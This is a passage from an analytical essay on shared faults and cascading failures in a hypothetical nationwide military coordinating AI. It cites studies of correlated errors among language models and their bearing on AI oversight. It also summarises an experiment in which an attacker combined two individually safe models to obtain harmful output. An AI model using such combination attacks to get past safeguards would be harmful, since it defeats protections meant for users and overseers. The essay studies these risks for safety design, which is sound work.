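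Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The critics' latest study had counted identical faults, but a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which they said used a method close to the one the critics preferred and confirmed their own result.

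Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this exchange, because they had measured joint failures and their critics had not. But students' programs of a few hundred lines are limited evidence about large military systems. The researchers confined their conclusion to the program they tested, and they did not claim that voting is useless. When three versions voted, the failure rate fell from about 700 in a million to about 40, though it would have fallen to about one if the versions had been independent.

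Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. More than half of those 48 never failed in a million further tests. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it occurred in all three programming languages.

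Voting among three programs cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, but that average makes voting look more dependable than it was. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Nearly all the others failed on about 419 inputs each, which suggests that at least two of their three programs had made the same mistake. Voting protected a group from one very bad program, but not from a mistake that most of its programs shared.

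### Errors that different AI models share

Some coordinating AIs may rely directly on a model's judgement, so it also matters whether different models misjudge the same situations. The best evidence comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. A larger set of 349 models showed the same pattern.

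Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but models from different companies could also make nearly identical ones. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A defence ministry that bought both as a safeguard would have gained very little extra protection against errors.

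More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. This is a problem for a buyer, who will naturally want the two most accurate models.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. On 98 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one.

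Models err together partly because some cases, such as an ambiguous radar track, are hard for all of them. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), several language models tried to interpret the same player's behaviour in the card game Hanabi. Differences in difficulty alone were enough to make joint errors about 4 to 11 times as common as they would be if the models erred independently.

### How much a second model adds

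When several models estimate a number and someone averages their answers, a standard formula gives the value of adding more. If *N* answers have errors with an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they are worth as much as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured *r* for small models that made rough numerical estimates. The correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By the formula, a second answer from the same model adds about a twentieth of an independent answer, and an answer from a different model adds about a quarter. Thirty answers from different models are worth only 1.65 independent ones, and no number of further models with the same correlation would raise that above 1.7.

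The formula is less useful for deciding whether to fire, where the danger is that every model is wrong at once. Chen (2026) tested 67 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and found that all of them failed on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 percent. The finding is based on 17 problems and comes from a company preprint with a single author, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But if the finding is broadly right, engineers should count joint failures directly, because correlations between pairs can make a group of models look safer than it is.

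Mixing models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30 percent of that possible gain. In Hanabi, four different Claude models jointly misread a player who had received a hint 7.5 percent of the time. Copies of one Claude model did so 9 percent of the time, although the copies were individually more accurate.

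In the invented country, suppose the AI gets one order in a million wrong, and an order goes out only if a second, equally accurate model agrees. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same order about once in 2,700 years. But if the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, a wrong order goes out every two days. The figure of one half is invented, but the studies of language models give no reason to expect their errors to be close to independent.

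None of these studies tested a military system, and models that track aircraft from different kinds of sensor might have less in common. Measurements of independence also go out of date. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating them whenever a developer updates a model. It also points out that models, however many there are, can judge work only by the requirements they are given. If those requirements don't mention medical helicopters, all the models may approve an order to shoot one down.

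### An outage and a row of stalled boats

The best-known recent common-cause failure happened in civilian computing on July 19, 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers that ran Microsoft Windows. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. Each computer crashed because it had received the same file, not because another computer had infected it.

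According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the new file called for 21 inputs, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. The software that checked updates before release was also designed for 21 inputs, so it approved the file. The file and the checker were therefore based on the same false assumption, much as two language models can share an error. The update was only for Windows, so organisations that also used Apple or Linux computers kept some of their machines working.

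The closest public military case is a US Navy exercise off California in May 2025. More than a dozen drone boats stopped because they did not follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises The Wall Street Journal's investigation *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). The boats used Lattice, autonomy software from the arms maker Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post hostile to the company, adds that the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats, that the stalled ones became a hazard to other vessels, and that crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning.

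Four sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life, but the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and don't point to a fundamental flaw in its technology. In a longer reply in Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company describes finding and fixing a fault in its Ghost X drone and cites thousands of flight hours as evidence of reliability.

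Anduril is right that tests should produce failures, and it is much better for them to happen in an exercise than in a war. But a drone's flight hours don't show how often many boats might stop together. These accounts also don't establish why the boats rejected their instructions. Either a defect in the software on every boat or one bad instruction sent to all of them would be a shared fault.

A collision in another Navy test that July was a different kind of failure. Reuters reported that one drone boat stalled and that a boat from a different maker ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software problem. The second boat was damaged because it was near the one that stalled.

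### Why an enemy looks for shared faults

If one AI directs 10,000 machines, an enemy who finds a defect in it may be able to disable all of them with little more effort than it takes to disable one drone through a defect in its motor. An enemy can therefore justify spending far more to find a defect in the AI. The enemy may also be able to study that defect in one captured machine without going near the others.

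The estimate of one bad day in 1,000 also stops being useful if the enemy can choose the day. An accidental shared fault would probably appear in peacetime, when the country could recover, but an enemy who knew about the fault would keep it secret until an attack, when losing every machine would do the most harm. Years without an incident are therefore weak evidence that no such fault exists.

A second model may offer less protection against an enemy than against accidents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that models from different makers can share weaknesses, partly because they may have learned from the same data, so an attack on one may also work on another. But an enemy can't count on a weakness still being there, or on using it twice, because the defender may fix it by chance in a routine update and the first attack will probably reveal it.

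### Correcting every machine at once

The best argument for a single AI is that engineers can correct it everywhere at once. Suppose a fault makes each machine fail one day in 10,000, and local conditions trigger it at different times in different machines. A single machine would run for an average of 27 years before failing this way. A fleet of 10,000 would have about one failure on the first day, and one correction could protect all the other machines. If each of the 50 regions had its own AI with different faults, engineers would have to find and repair them separately, with only 200 machines per region in which to detect them. Retraining thousands of human operators would take even longer.

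When one AI runs many machines, operators can correct them all at once, and for routine orders this advantage may well outweigh the danger of shared faults. It depends on whether the first failure is small, someone recognises it, and the machines can still receive the correction. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the replacement, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

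The system that sends corrections to every machine can also send every machine a new mistake. Releasing updates in stages reduces that risk but leaves some machines with the old fault for longer. Central correction helps least with a fault that first appears in a large attack, because all the regions may encounter it within the same few minutes. In 1991, a software correction for the Patriot missile defense system reached Dhahran one day after a Patriot battery there failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile.

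## How one failure spreads through linked systems

A shared fault can disable machines that have no contact with each other. A failure can also spread from one machine to other working machines, as when a Navy drone boat ran into another that had stalled. How far it spreads depends largely on coupling, which is how quickly and directly a failure in one part affects others.

### Coupling and complexity

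The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies make serious accidents inevitable, or "normal". He developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which he blamed on the system rather than its operators. Systems are prone to such accidents when they are both complex and tightly coupled. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a system as complex when no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action, and as tightly coupled when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time.

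The properties are separate, as some tasks from the invented country illustrate:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Fuel deliveries within one region | One battery firing at one missile |
| **Complex interactions** | Peacetime patrols across all 50 regions | Air defence of the whole country during an attack |

A coordinating AI makes military tasks more complex and more tightly coupled. It adds complexity because an order in one region changes the combined picture that the AI uses to choose orders in all the others. It also replaces phone calls between regional headquarters, which took minutes and gave an officer a chance to object, so the coupling becomes tighter. Golden Dome's planned shift to more automation as a threat accelerates would tighten it further during an attack.

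Perrow doubted that extra safeguards solve the problem, because they add parts that can interact in new ways. In 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's description but reject his conclusion. They argue that he considers only one safeguard, redundancy, meaning backups and extra protective devices. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling without necessarily making the system more complex. Simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but they are somewhat slower and less efficient. The loss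 of speed matters in air defence, because speed is the main reason for using a coordinating AI.

### One false track

Suppose a radar in region 12 detects a flock of birds at night. The software wrongly combines the radar report with a heat camera's report of a fishing boat, so the fused picture shows a cruise missile that doesn't exist.

| Time | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
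| 0 seconds | The false missile enters the picture that all 50 regions share | A radar at another site looks for the same object |
| 20 seconds | The AI sends 40 interceptor drones from region 13 to region 12 and turns region 13's coastal radar towards the track | The AI waits for another look before it takes machines from a neighbour |
| 2 minutes | Nothing is watching region 13's coast, and the AI treats the silence as a sign of jamming before an attack | The AI checks whether its own orders caused the silence |
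| 3 minutes | The AI moves drones and a radar from region 14 to region 13 | An officer in region 13 looks at the coast with equipment the AI doesn't control |
| 5 minutes | Region 14's coast has also gone silent, and the AI sees a second attack | The same checks, with fewer machines left to carry them out |

No machine has broken down, and each order makes sense if the AI's picture of the situation is right. In the third row, however, the AI mistakenly counts an effect of its own order as evidence about the enemy. Suppose it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against an attack on region 13. A missile reported in a neighbouring region makes an attack 50 times as likely in the AI's odds, which shortens them to 20 to 1 against. Silent sensors are normally 20 times as common during an attack as at other times, so the AI multiplies by 20 again, which makes the odds even. But the AI had turned the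 radar away itself, so the radar would have been silent whether or not an enemy was coming. The right multiplier was 1, which would have left the odds at 20 to 1 against, or a chance of about 5 percent. If a second radar had also shown that the missile report was false, the odds would have gone back to 1,000 to 1 against.

A delay uses up time that the defence may need. If a cruise missile is ten minutes from its target, a 30-second wait takes a twentieth of the time available, which seems acceptable before stripping a neighbouring region of its defences. If a hypersonic missile is 90 seconds away, the same wait takes a third. Like any check, the wait is also useless if the same radar just detects the same birds again.

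### AT&T, January 1990

The American telephone network suffered a failure of this kind on January 15, 1990. According to AT&T's technical account, a long-distance switch in New York had a minor hardware problem at about 2:30 p.m. It stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, and automatically signaled the connected switches not to send it any. This was routine, and callers would not normally have noticed.

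The trouble began when the New York switch came back and started sending messages to set up new calls. Each receiving switch had to update its record of New York's status. BTW Media explains that if two of these messages arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, the later one could damage data in the receiving processor while it was still making the update. The processor then restarted. Each processor had a duplicate to take over, but the duplicate received the same pattern of messages and could fail in the same way. When the affected switch recovered, it sent out its own call messages, which could disable other switches.

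The failures cycled through all 114 of AT&T's switches for nine hours and blocked more than 50 million calls, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now*. The cause was one misplaced instruction in the recovery software. AT&T had loaded that software on every switch in mid-December, according to a trade magazine report citing Larry Seese, its director of technology development (Neumann, 1990, *Cause of AT&T network failure*). The company had tested the code rigorously, and it had run for about a month without a collapse.

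The outage needed both a shared fault and tight coupling. The New York switch's messages did harm elsewhere only because other switches contained the same bad instruction, which would have stayed harmless for longer if the switches had not reacted to each other within fractions of a second. AT&T's earlier outages, caused by cut cables or trouble at single offices, had all been local or regional. After more telephone failures in 1991, the federal regulator prepared to ask companies for safeguards to stop failures spreading from one part of a network to another, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*.

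A simple formula shows why links matter so much. Suppose each failed region is linked to *k* others and makes each of them fail with probability *q*. On average, it causes *R* = *kq* further failures. If *R* is below 1, one failure leads to an expected total of at most

1 / (1 − *R*)

failed regions, including the first. If *R* is above 1, the failure can grow until it has reached most of the country.

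If a region has four neighbours and a 10 percent chance (*q*) of passing its failure to each, *R* is 0.4 and the expected total is at most 1.7 failed regions. If a shared picture links each region to all 49 others and *q* is still 10 percent, *R* is 4.9. Engineers would have to cut *q* to about 0.8 percent to bring *R* back to 0.4. The formula assumes that each link is independent, which would be false if the regions shared a fault. At AT&T, every switch that received the wrong pair of messages was vulnerable to the same damage.

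### Whether good organisations can prevent such accidents

Perrow's critics in high-reliability theory think organisations matter more than he allows. They looked for common habits among groups that do dangerous work with few accidents, including the crews of two aircraft carriers and American air traffic controllers. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists habits such as leaders putting safety first, keeping independent backup channels, training constantly, studying near misses, and giving the people closest to a danger the authority to act on it.

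Dulac and colleagues object that these groups don't test Perrow's theory, because their work is neither very complex nor tightly coupled. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors, controlled each handover between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Aircraft carriers can delay or divert flights in peacetime, but in war they have other priorities. The American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake under combat conditions. This objection is convincing, so we can infer little from air traffic control's good record about a national air defence under attack.

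The political scientist Scott Sagan tested high-reliability theory by studying American nuclear forces. If the theory works anywhere, it should work there, because the forces had money, discipline and strict procedures, and everyone involved wanted to avoid an accidental war. Sagan still found records of a series of close calls in formerly classified archives.

Two such failures happened during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. On October 25, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an air base in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signaling that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. On October 28, radar operators detected a satellite near Cuba just as somebody loaded a tape that simulated a Soviet attack. Commanders received a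 report of a missile launch and learned it was false only when nothing exploded. The satellite and the tape were each harmless alone, and a safety engineer probably wouldn't have thought to list the combination in advance.

*Limits of safety* (1995), a summary of Sagan's research, gives three reasons why such organisations can't become perfectly safe. Backups often create hidden ways for several parts to fail together. Tight coupling means that when one system fails, others quickly follow. People protect their own interests, which limits what an organisation learns from its accidents.

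None of these incidents led to a war, but the record can't settle whether the safeguards deserve the credit. A defender of high-reliability theory can say they do, while Sagan gives more credit to individual common sense and luck. By the rule for failure-free tests, about 75 years without an accidental nuclear war shows with 95 percent confidence only that such wars happen less than about once in 25 years on average, which is too weak a limit to establish safety. The record is also limited as evidence because people could be reading it only if the worst had not happened.

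Perrow's theory predicts that a nationwide coordinating AI will eventually have a serious accident, caused by a combination of events that nobody foresaw, and that more backups won't prevent it. High-reliability theory predicts that a well-run force could make such accidents very rare, but this depends on habits that a coordinating AI makes harder to keep. The AI moves decisions away from the people closest to the danger, and its operators can't regularly practise handling large attacks. Perrow's prediction therefore seems more accurate for a nationwide defence under attack, though designers can still choose how tightly to couple the regions.

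### Errors that arise between AI agents

A coordinating AI may consist of several agents that pass work to each other. In conventional software, engineers specify in advance what one part can send to another. But agents write their messages as they go, often in ordinary language, so testers don't know exactly what each agent will receive. Richard and colleagues describe four ways the whole system can fail even though each agent passed its own tests.

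**Emergence** is behaviour that nobody can trace to one agent. Suppose 50 regional agents each have instructions to keep a reserve of drones and to borrow from whichever neighbour has the most. Drones might then fly from region to region all night, even though every agent followed its instructions.

**Joint inconsistency** occurs when outputs that are valid separately contradict each other once combined. For example, one agent assigns a mobile radar to watch the northern coast from ten o'clock, and another schedules the same radar to move at ten.

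The false missile report spread by **propagation**, in which an error passes along a chain of agents and seems more credible each time one repeats it. The first agent reports a possible missile, the second drops the word "possible", and the third plans a response to a confirmed attack. Richard and colleagues conclude from earlier work that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are linked than on the error itself.

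Configuration is how engineers connect the agents. The same agents may do well when they all report to one coordinator and badly when they work in a chain. Two studies cited in the review found that the choice of software framework affected performance about as much as the choice of model.

The review also reports an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) in which an attacker tried to get harmful output from two models. Each model complied less than 3 percent of the time when used separately, but the attacker succeeded 43 percent of the time by combining them. This is good evidence that components that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Because the experiment tested deliberate attacks, it does not measure how often honest errors spread through a command network.

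Ordinary errors are hard to measure because agents vary so much from run to run. In another analysis that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this random variation. An apparent improvement could therefore be luck, and it takes many runs to show that one pattern of links limits the spread of errors better than another. Testing every combination of agent states is also impractical. If each agent can be in ten states, five agents have 100,000 combinations and ten agents have ten billion.

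Testers can plant a known error at one handover and record how far it spreads. They could start from a published list of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail. Engineers could also put a check at each handover. Xing and Lin suggest that a planning agent should reject a model's output if the model is too uncertain, and either ask a person or fall back on a simpler method. This would stop outputs with low confidence scores, but not a false missile detection that the software had scored highly. Richard and colleagues point out the same weakness in a related proposal, whose checks catch malformed messages but miss well-formed ones that are wrong. Both ideas are still proposals.

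### The Flash Crash and its five-second pause

Financial markets are a real example of automated systems with different owners reacting to each other. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast.

The American securities and futures regulators published a joint account that September. An investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the overall level of the market. It sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and soon sold them on to each other. These trades raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep what they bought.

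At 2:45 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling a little longer, and a few sold for one cent.

The five-second pause was hardly long enough for a person to understand what was happening, but it interrupted programs that were reacting to each other many times a second. It is the best real-world example of a short delay that may have stopped a chain of automated reactions. It is only one case, however, and prices might have recovered without the pause. Researchers also disagree about how much of the fall the fund's program caused.

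### When two automated forces react to each other

Some military writers fear a "flash war", in which opposing automated forces escalate faster than anyone can intervene. In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) compare it to a stock market crash and imagine two armies losing stability within milliseconds. They write that the causes of such crashes are still unknown, which is too strong a claim for the 2010 crash, because regulators have published an account of its causes.

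If each side's AI treats the other side's movements as evidence of hostile intent and responds with movements of its own, each response will prompt another. The exchange could happen so quickly that one side fires before any official can find out what started it.

Whether a mistaken launch escalates depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Suppose country A sends out ten extra drones by mistake, and each side then sends out *g* drones for every extra one it sees. One full exchange, from A to B and back, multiplies the number by *g*<sup>2</sup>. If *g* is 0.8, each of A's moves is smaller than its last, and A ends up with about 28 extra drones in the air. If *g* is 1.2, each move is 44 percent larger than the last, and after ten exchanges A is sending out more than 380 at once.

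Whether the numbers grow depends on *g*, not speed, so two slow human staffs who overreact to each other would also escalate. But slower exchanges give the two governments more time to talk. Ten exchanges take five hours if each lasts half an hour, but only thirty seconds if each lasts three seconds.

There are good reasons to doubt that a war would start this way. Software can exchange signals in milliseconds, but drones, ships and missiles need minutes or hours to move, which gives governments time to intervene. Programmers can set *g* below 1, or forbid the AI to fire first. People have often escalated by mistake too, and an AI might be less likely to escalate than a frightened officer. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile threatens the other side much less than a drone that crosses its border.

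The evidence is too weak to settle the matter. Simpson and colleagues offer an analogy but did not simulate two opposing forces. Simulations can show that escalation is possible, but the outcome depends heavily on how strongly the builders make each side react, as it does with *g* above. The real values are secret and may change in a crisis. For example, a government could push *g* above 1 by handing more control to its AI as tension rises.

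Unlike the stock market, two hostile armies also have no shared authority that could stop them both at once. In 2010, buyers and sellers all used an exchange that could do this. Each army could pause its own machines, but it would fear that the other side would use the pause to attack. The two sides would have to agree on a pause in advance, and each would need some way to see that the other was keeping to it.

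### The claim that AI makes command fragile

Simpson and colleagues make a broader claim that applies even when there is only one automated force. They argue that as a country gives more command decisions to AI, its forces get better at handling familiar events but worse at handling rare ones, which they call the "fragility trap". An AI learns a simplified model of the world, and the details its designers left out may be the ones that matter in a surprise attack. Because the AI will still decide quickly, its wrong decisions can speed up a collapse. Frequent retraining and artificial data don't solve this, because neither can expose the AI to a war that nobody foresaw.

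One question is whether anyone should automate a decision to use deadly force when the AI is 99 percent confident but the remaining 1 percent could mean irreversible strategic harm. The chance of at least one such error grows as the system makes more of these decisions.

The paper reports no experiment, and it doesn't show that human staffs are less fragile. Officers have missed surprise attacks throughout history, and enemies try to exploit officers' assumptions too. The paper is convincing on one narrower point, that a long record of good routine decisions is poor evidence of how well decisions will hold up on the first day of a war.

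Simpson and colleagues would let AI take full control of defending against a volley of hypersonic missiles, where doing nothing could be worse than a mistake, but not let it approve a hypersonic attack, where context matters more than speed. They also want forces to deliberately cause small, controlled failures and learn from them. In the invented country, engineers could insert a false track during an exercise and see how many regions sent machines after it. That would reveal some dangerous links before an enemy found them.

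## Dividing control so that a failure stays local

The false track in region 12 left the coasts of regions 13 and 14 unwatched because one AI could move machines in all three. If each region had its own controller, which could refuse to lend its machines, the mistake would probably have stayed in region 12. A drawback of dividing control this way is that a controller could also refuse a sensible request.

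### Three ways to arrange control

In a central design, one controller holds the whole picture and gives every order. In a layered design, regional controllers fight in their own areas, while a national controller sets priorities and moves resources between them. In a fully distributed design, each machine picks its own task from what it and its neighbours can see. For the invented country, the choice looks like this:

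| Design | What stops when a controller fails | What coordination costs |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Orders to all 10,000 machines | All data must reach one place, and one program must handle everything |
| Layered | Orders to 200 machines if a regional controller fails; help between regions if the national one fails | Regions must hand over targets at their borders, and may fire at the same target |
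| Fully distributed | One machine | Machines may chase the same target and ignore another |

The table covers only controllers that stop running. A national controller that keeps running but sends out bad priorities can still harm all 50 regions, unless the regional controllers are allowed to overrule it.

Without coordination, drones can destroy fewer targets. For example, if ten drones that never miss face ten targets, a central controller can assign each drone a different target and destroy all ten. If each drone instead picks a target at random, each target has a 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, probability of surviving, so the drones destroy only six or seven on average. Drones that broadcast their choices to each other do better, but an enemy can jam the broadcasts. Linking every machine directly to every other is also impractical in a large force, since 10,000 machines form about 50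 million pairs.

Naval planners who want to spread out a fleet face the same problem. CIMSEC's *Transitioning Away from the Carrier Strike Group and Toward Distributed Maritime Operations* quotes a retired captain, Anthony Cowden, who calls the ability to coordinate a strike the "single point of failure" of a distributed force. Adding members can also overload the links between them. Adams describes an exercise with the American military's worldwide command network, which passed messages well enough in routine use but slowed badly when more regional centres joined.

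### The Eastport report

The panel that Parnas left later made a detailed case for dividing control in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The panel criticised the designs that contractors had proposed for SDI. These closely followed an ideal described in an earlier government study, in which every sensor and weapon had all the information it might need. The panel thought the designs would probably fail because the software would be too complicated to write and impossible to test adequately.

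The panel wanted a hierarchy like an army's chain of command, in which the commander-in-chief does not direct each soldier. Small battle groups of sensors and weapons would fight locally and send condensed reports upwards. The panel reasoned that missiles move slowly compared with radio signals, so the further apart two events are, the more time there is to coordinate the responses. Sensors a few hundred kilometres apart might compare measurements every hundredth of a second, while a higher command that combined reports from many groups could update its picture about once a second. A missile defence can work with records that differ from place to place, unlike a bank, whose computers must agree on every transaction.

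In the panel's preliminary analysis and simulations, weapons that chose their own targets from local data needed about 20 percent more shots than perfectly coordinated weapons to destroy the same number of missiles just after launch. The extra weapons would be expensive, because sensors and weapons made up nearly all of the expected cost and software only a few percent. The panel thought they were worth the money, and warned that designers who tried to save weapons with cleverer software could produce a cheaper system that "simply does not work". The 20 percent estimate applies only to the first minutes of a missile's flight. Later in the flight, the panel still wanted coordination across the whole defence to keep too many warheads from converging on one area, and it admitted that only simulation could test this.

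If a type of offensive missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly the same share of hits in a war, because one missile's malfunction doesn't usually cause another's. The Eastport Study Group's boldest claim was that independent battle groups would allow the same inference, and that if each group worked when tested separately, the whole defence would work.

The inference fails if the groups share a fault. When 50 regions run the same program, 50 successful tests under the same conditions are closer to one test than to 50. The panel partly anticipated this and expected different companies to supply different groups, so that one group's errors would be unlikely to recur in another. But Knight and Leveson found the following year that separately written programs often share mistakes.

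### Whether the parts would fail separately

Parnas wrote his essays before the panel finished its report, but one passage applies directly to it. It concerns "fail-soft" software, which keeps working with less ability after part of it fails. He had seen such software succeed only when four conditions held:

- Past experience shows which failures are likely.
- Failures of the parts are rare and independent.
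- The system has spare capacity.
- A missed deadline does no lasting harm.

He thought SDI's battle management met none of the four. In the invented country, peacetime patrols could meet all of them. Air defence in a large attack fails at least the last, and an enemy who chooses what to attack undermines the first two.

By Adams's account, he told a Senate subcommittee in December 1985 that backups help when parts fail independently but don't correct a design error. He also warns in his essays that software becomes harder to build as the number of separately modified parts and the connections between them grow. This counts against having many suppliers. If all 50 regions exchanged data directly, engineers would have 1,225 connections to maintain. A hierarchy needs only 50, one from each region to the national controller, which is a good reason to prefer a layered design to a fully distributed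 one.

In *Star Wars Software*, panel members Cohen and Seitz (1986) replied to later criticism from Parnas, complaining that he was answering his own concerns and not their report.

Parnas and Seitz later advised the Office of Technology Assessment on *SDI* (1988), a study for Congress, which called dependable missile defence software "a formidable challenge" because realistic tests were so difficult. In a passage that Adams quotes, the office found no way to ensure that the software would not fail catastrophically when first used. The panel was probably right that the defence should be divided, because a divided defence is easier to test and loses less when one part breaks. But Parnas was right that dividing it gives no grounds for high confidence that it would work in a first battle.

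### Golden Dome's "disaggregation"

Gibson, the deputy head of Golden Dome, said in August 2026 that its architecture is "absolutely based on disaggregation" and on the ability to connect things differently, according to DefenseScoop. He seems to mean the same separation of sensors, weapons and control that Rafferty described.

Letting any radar serve any interceptor could make failures less local. Today a false track on one air defence unit's radar mostly misleads that unit, but on a shared network it can mislead many. Guetlein has said that all the components can operate independently, which suggests a remedy, since a unit could fall back on its own equipment. But the Pentagon has not published the architecture, so outsiders can't check whether a unit that lost its links would still have a working radar, a current map and permission to fire.

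Gibson stated a principle without the limit a tester would need, such as "no single failure may idle more than 2 percent of the machines". SDI had the same gap. The Eastport Study Group noted that the military had not yet written operational requirements for the defence and that contractors had used the earlier study instead.

### Cells

A cell is a group of machines with its own control, built so that a failure inside it doesn't spread. If each of the invented country's 50 regions is a cell and one fails, 200 machines stop, or 2 percent of the total. Civilian engineers use the same idea. Cloud computing companies can divide customers among separate copies of a service, and grid operators can disconnect a failing area to protect the rest. Their task is easier in one respect, because a customer's request doesn't cross into another cell as a cruise missile can.

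A separate controller is only the beginning. Each cell also needs its own supply of whatever could otherwise carry a failure across:

| What each cell needs | What can happen if cells share it |
|---|---|
| Control | One crashed controller leaves every region without orders |
| Data | One false track enters every region's picture |
| Power | One failed substation shuts down several regions' computers |
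| Communications | One jammed satellite silences every region |
| Software version | One bad update reaches every region on the same day |

In 1989, the Heritage Foundation made part of this argument about the Strategic Defense Initiative when it recommended separate software packages on many dispersed computers and several different means of communication.

Cells limit the size of each failure but don't make failures rarer. If each of the 50 cells fails independently on one day in 1,000, the country will lose a cell about every 20 days. A single national controller with the same failure rate would fail only once in 2.7 years, but it would stop every machine. In either case, an average of ten machines are out of action each day. With cells, each failure stops only 200 machines, and three or more cells fail on the same day only about once in 145 years.

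That last figure holds only if the cells fail independently. If one in ten of each cell's failures comes from something that stops all 50 cells at once, the country loses every machine about once in 27 years, and dividing control into cells does not prevent those losses.

Cells that share a model, map or time signal can all fail together. If every cell runs the same model, a decoy that works in one region will probably work in the others. If every cell loads a map on which a no-fire zone begins two kilometres too far north, interceptors may fire over a village the zone should cover, whichever cell controls them. The shared time signal is easier to overlook. Software can combine reports from two radars only if it has the time of each detection, and a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second will appear 250 metres out of place if one radar's clock is a second slow. When all the cells set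 their clocks by the same satellites, a fault in that signal can spoil tracks all over the country.

Engineers can weaken some of these links. A cell could keep its own clock and ignore a sudden jump in the satellites' time. Cells could load a new map on different days and keep the old one as a backup. However, a new no-fire zone around a field hospital has to reach every cell at once, and if 50 cells use separately maintained maps, any one of those maps could leave the hospital out. Some data will have to be shared, and the people who maintain it need stricter checks than those who maintain one cell's data.

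Cells must also be the right size and have spare capacity. The Eastport Study Group could not decide between 400 large weapon platforms and 40,000 small ones, though it suspected that many small ones would survive better. Cutting the invented country's cells from 200 machines to 20 would reduce the loss from one failure to 0.2 percent, but more than triple the total length of the borders across which cells must hand over targets. When a cell of 200 machines fails, each of its four neighbours must take on the work of 50 more machines, which increases its load by a quarter. Without spare capacity, they may fail too.

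### Voting between copies

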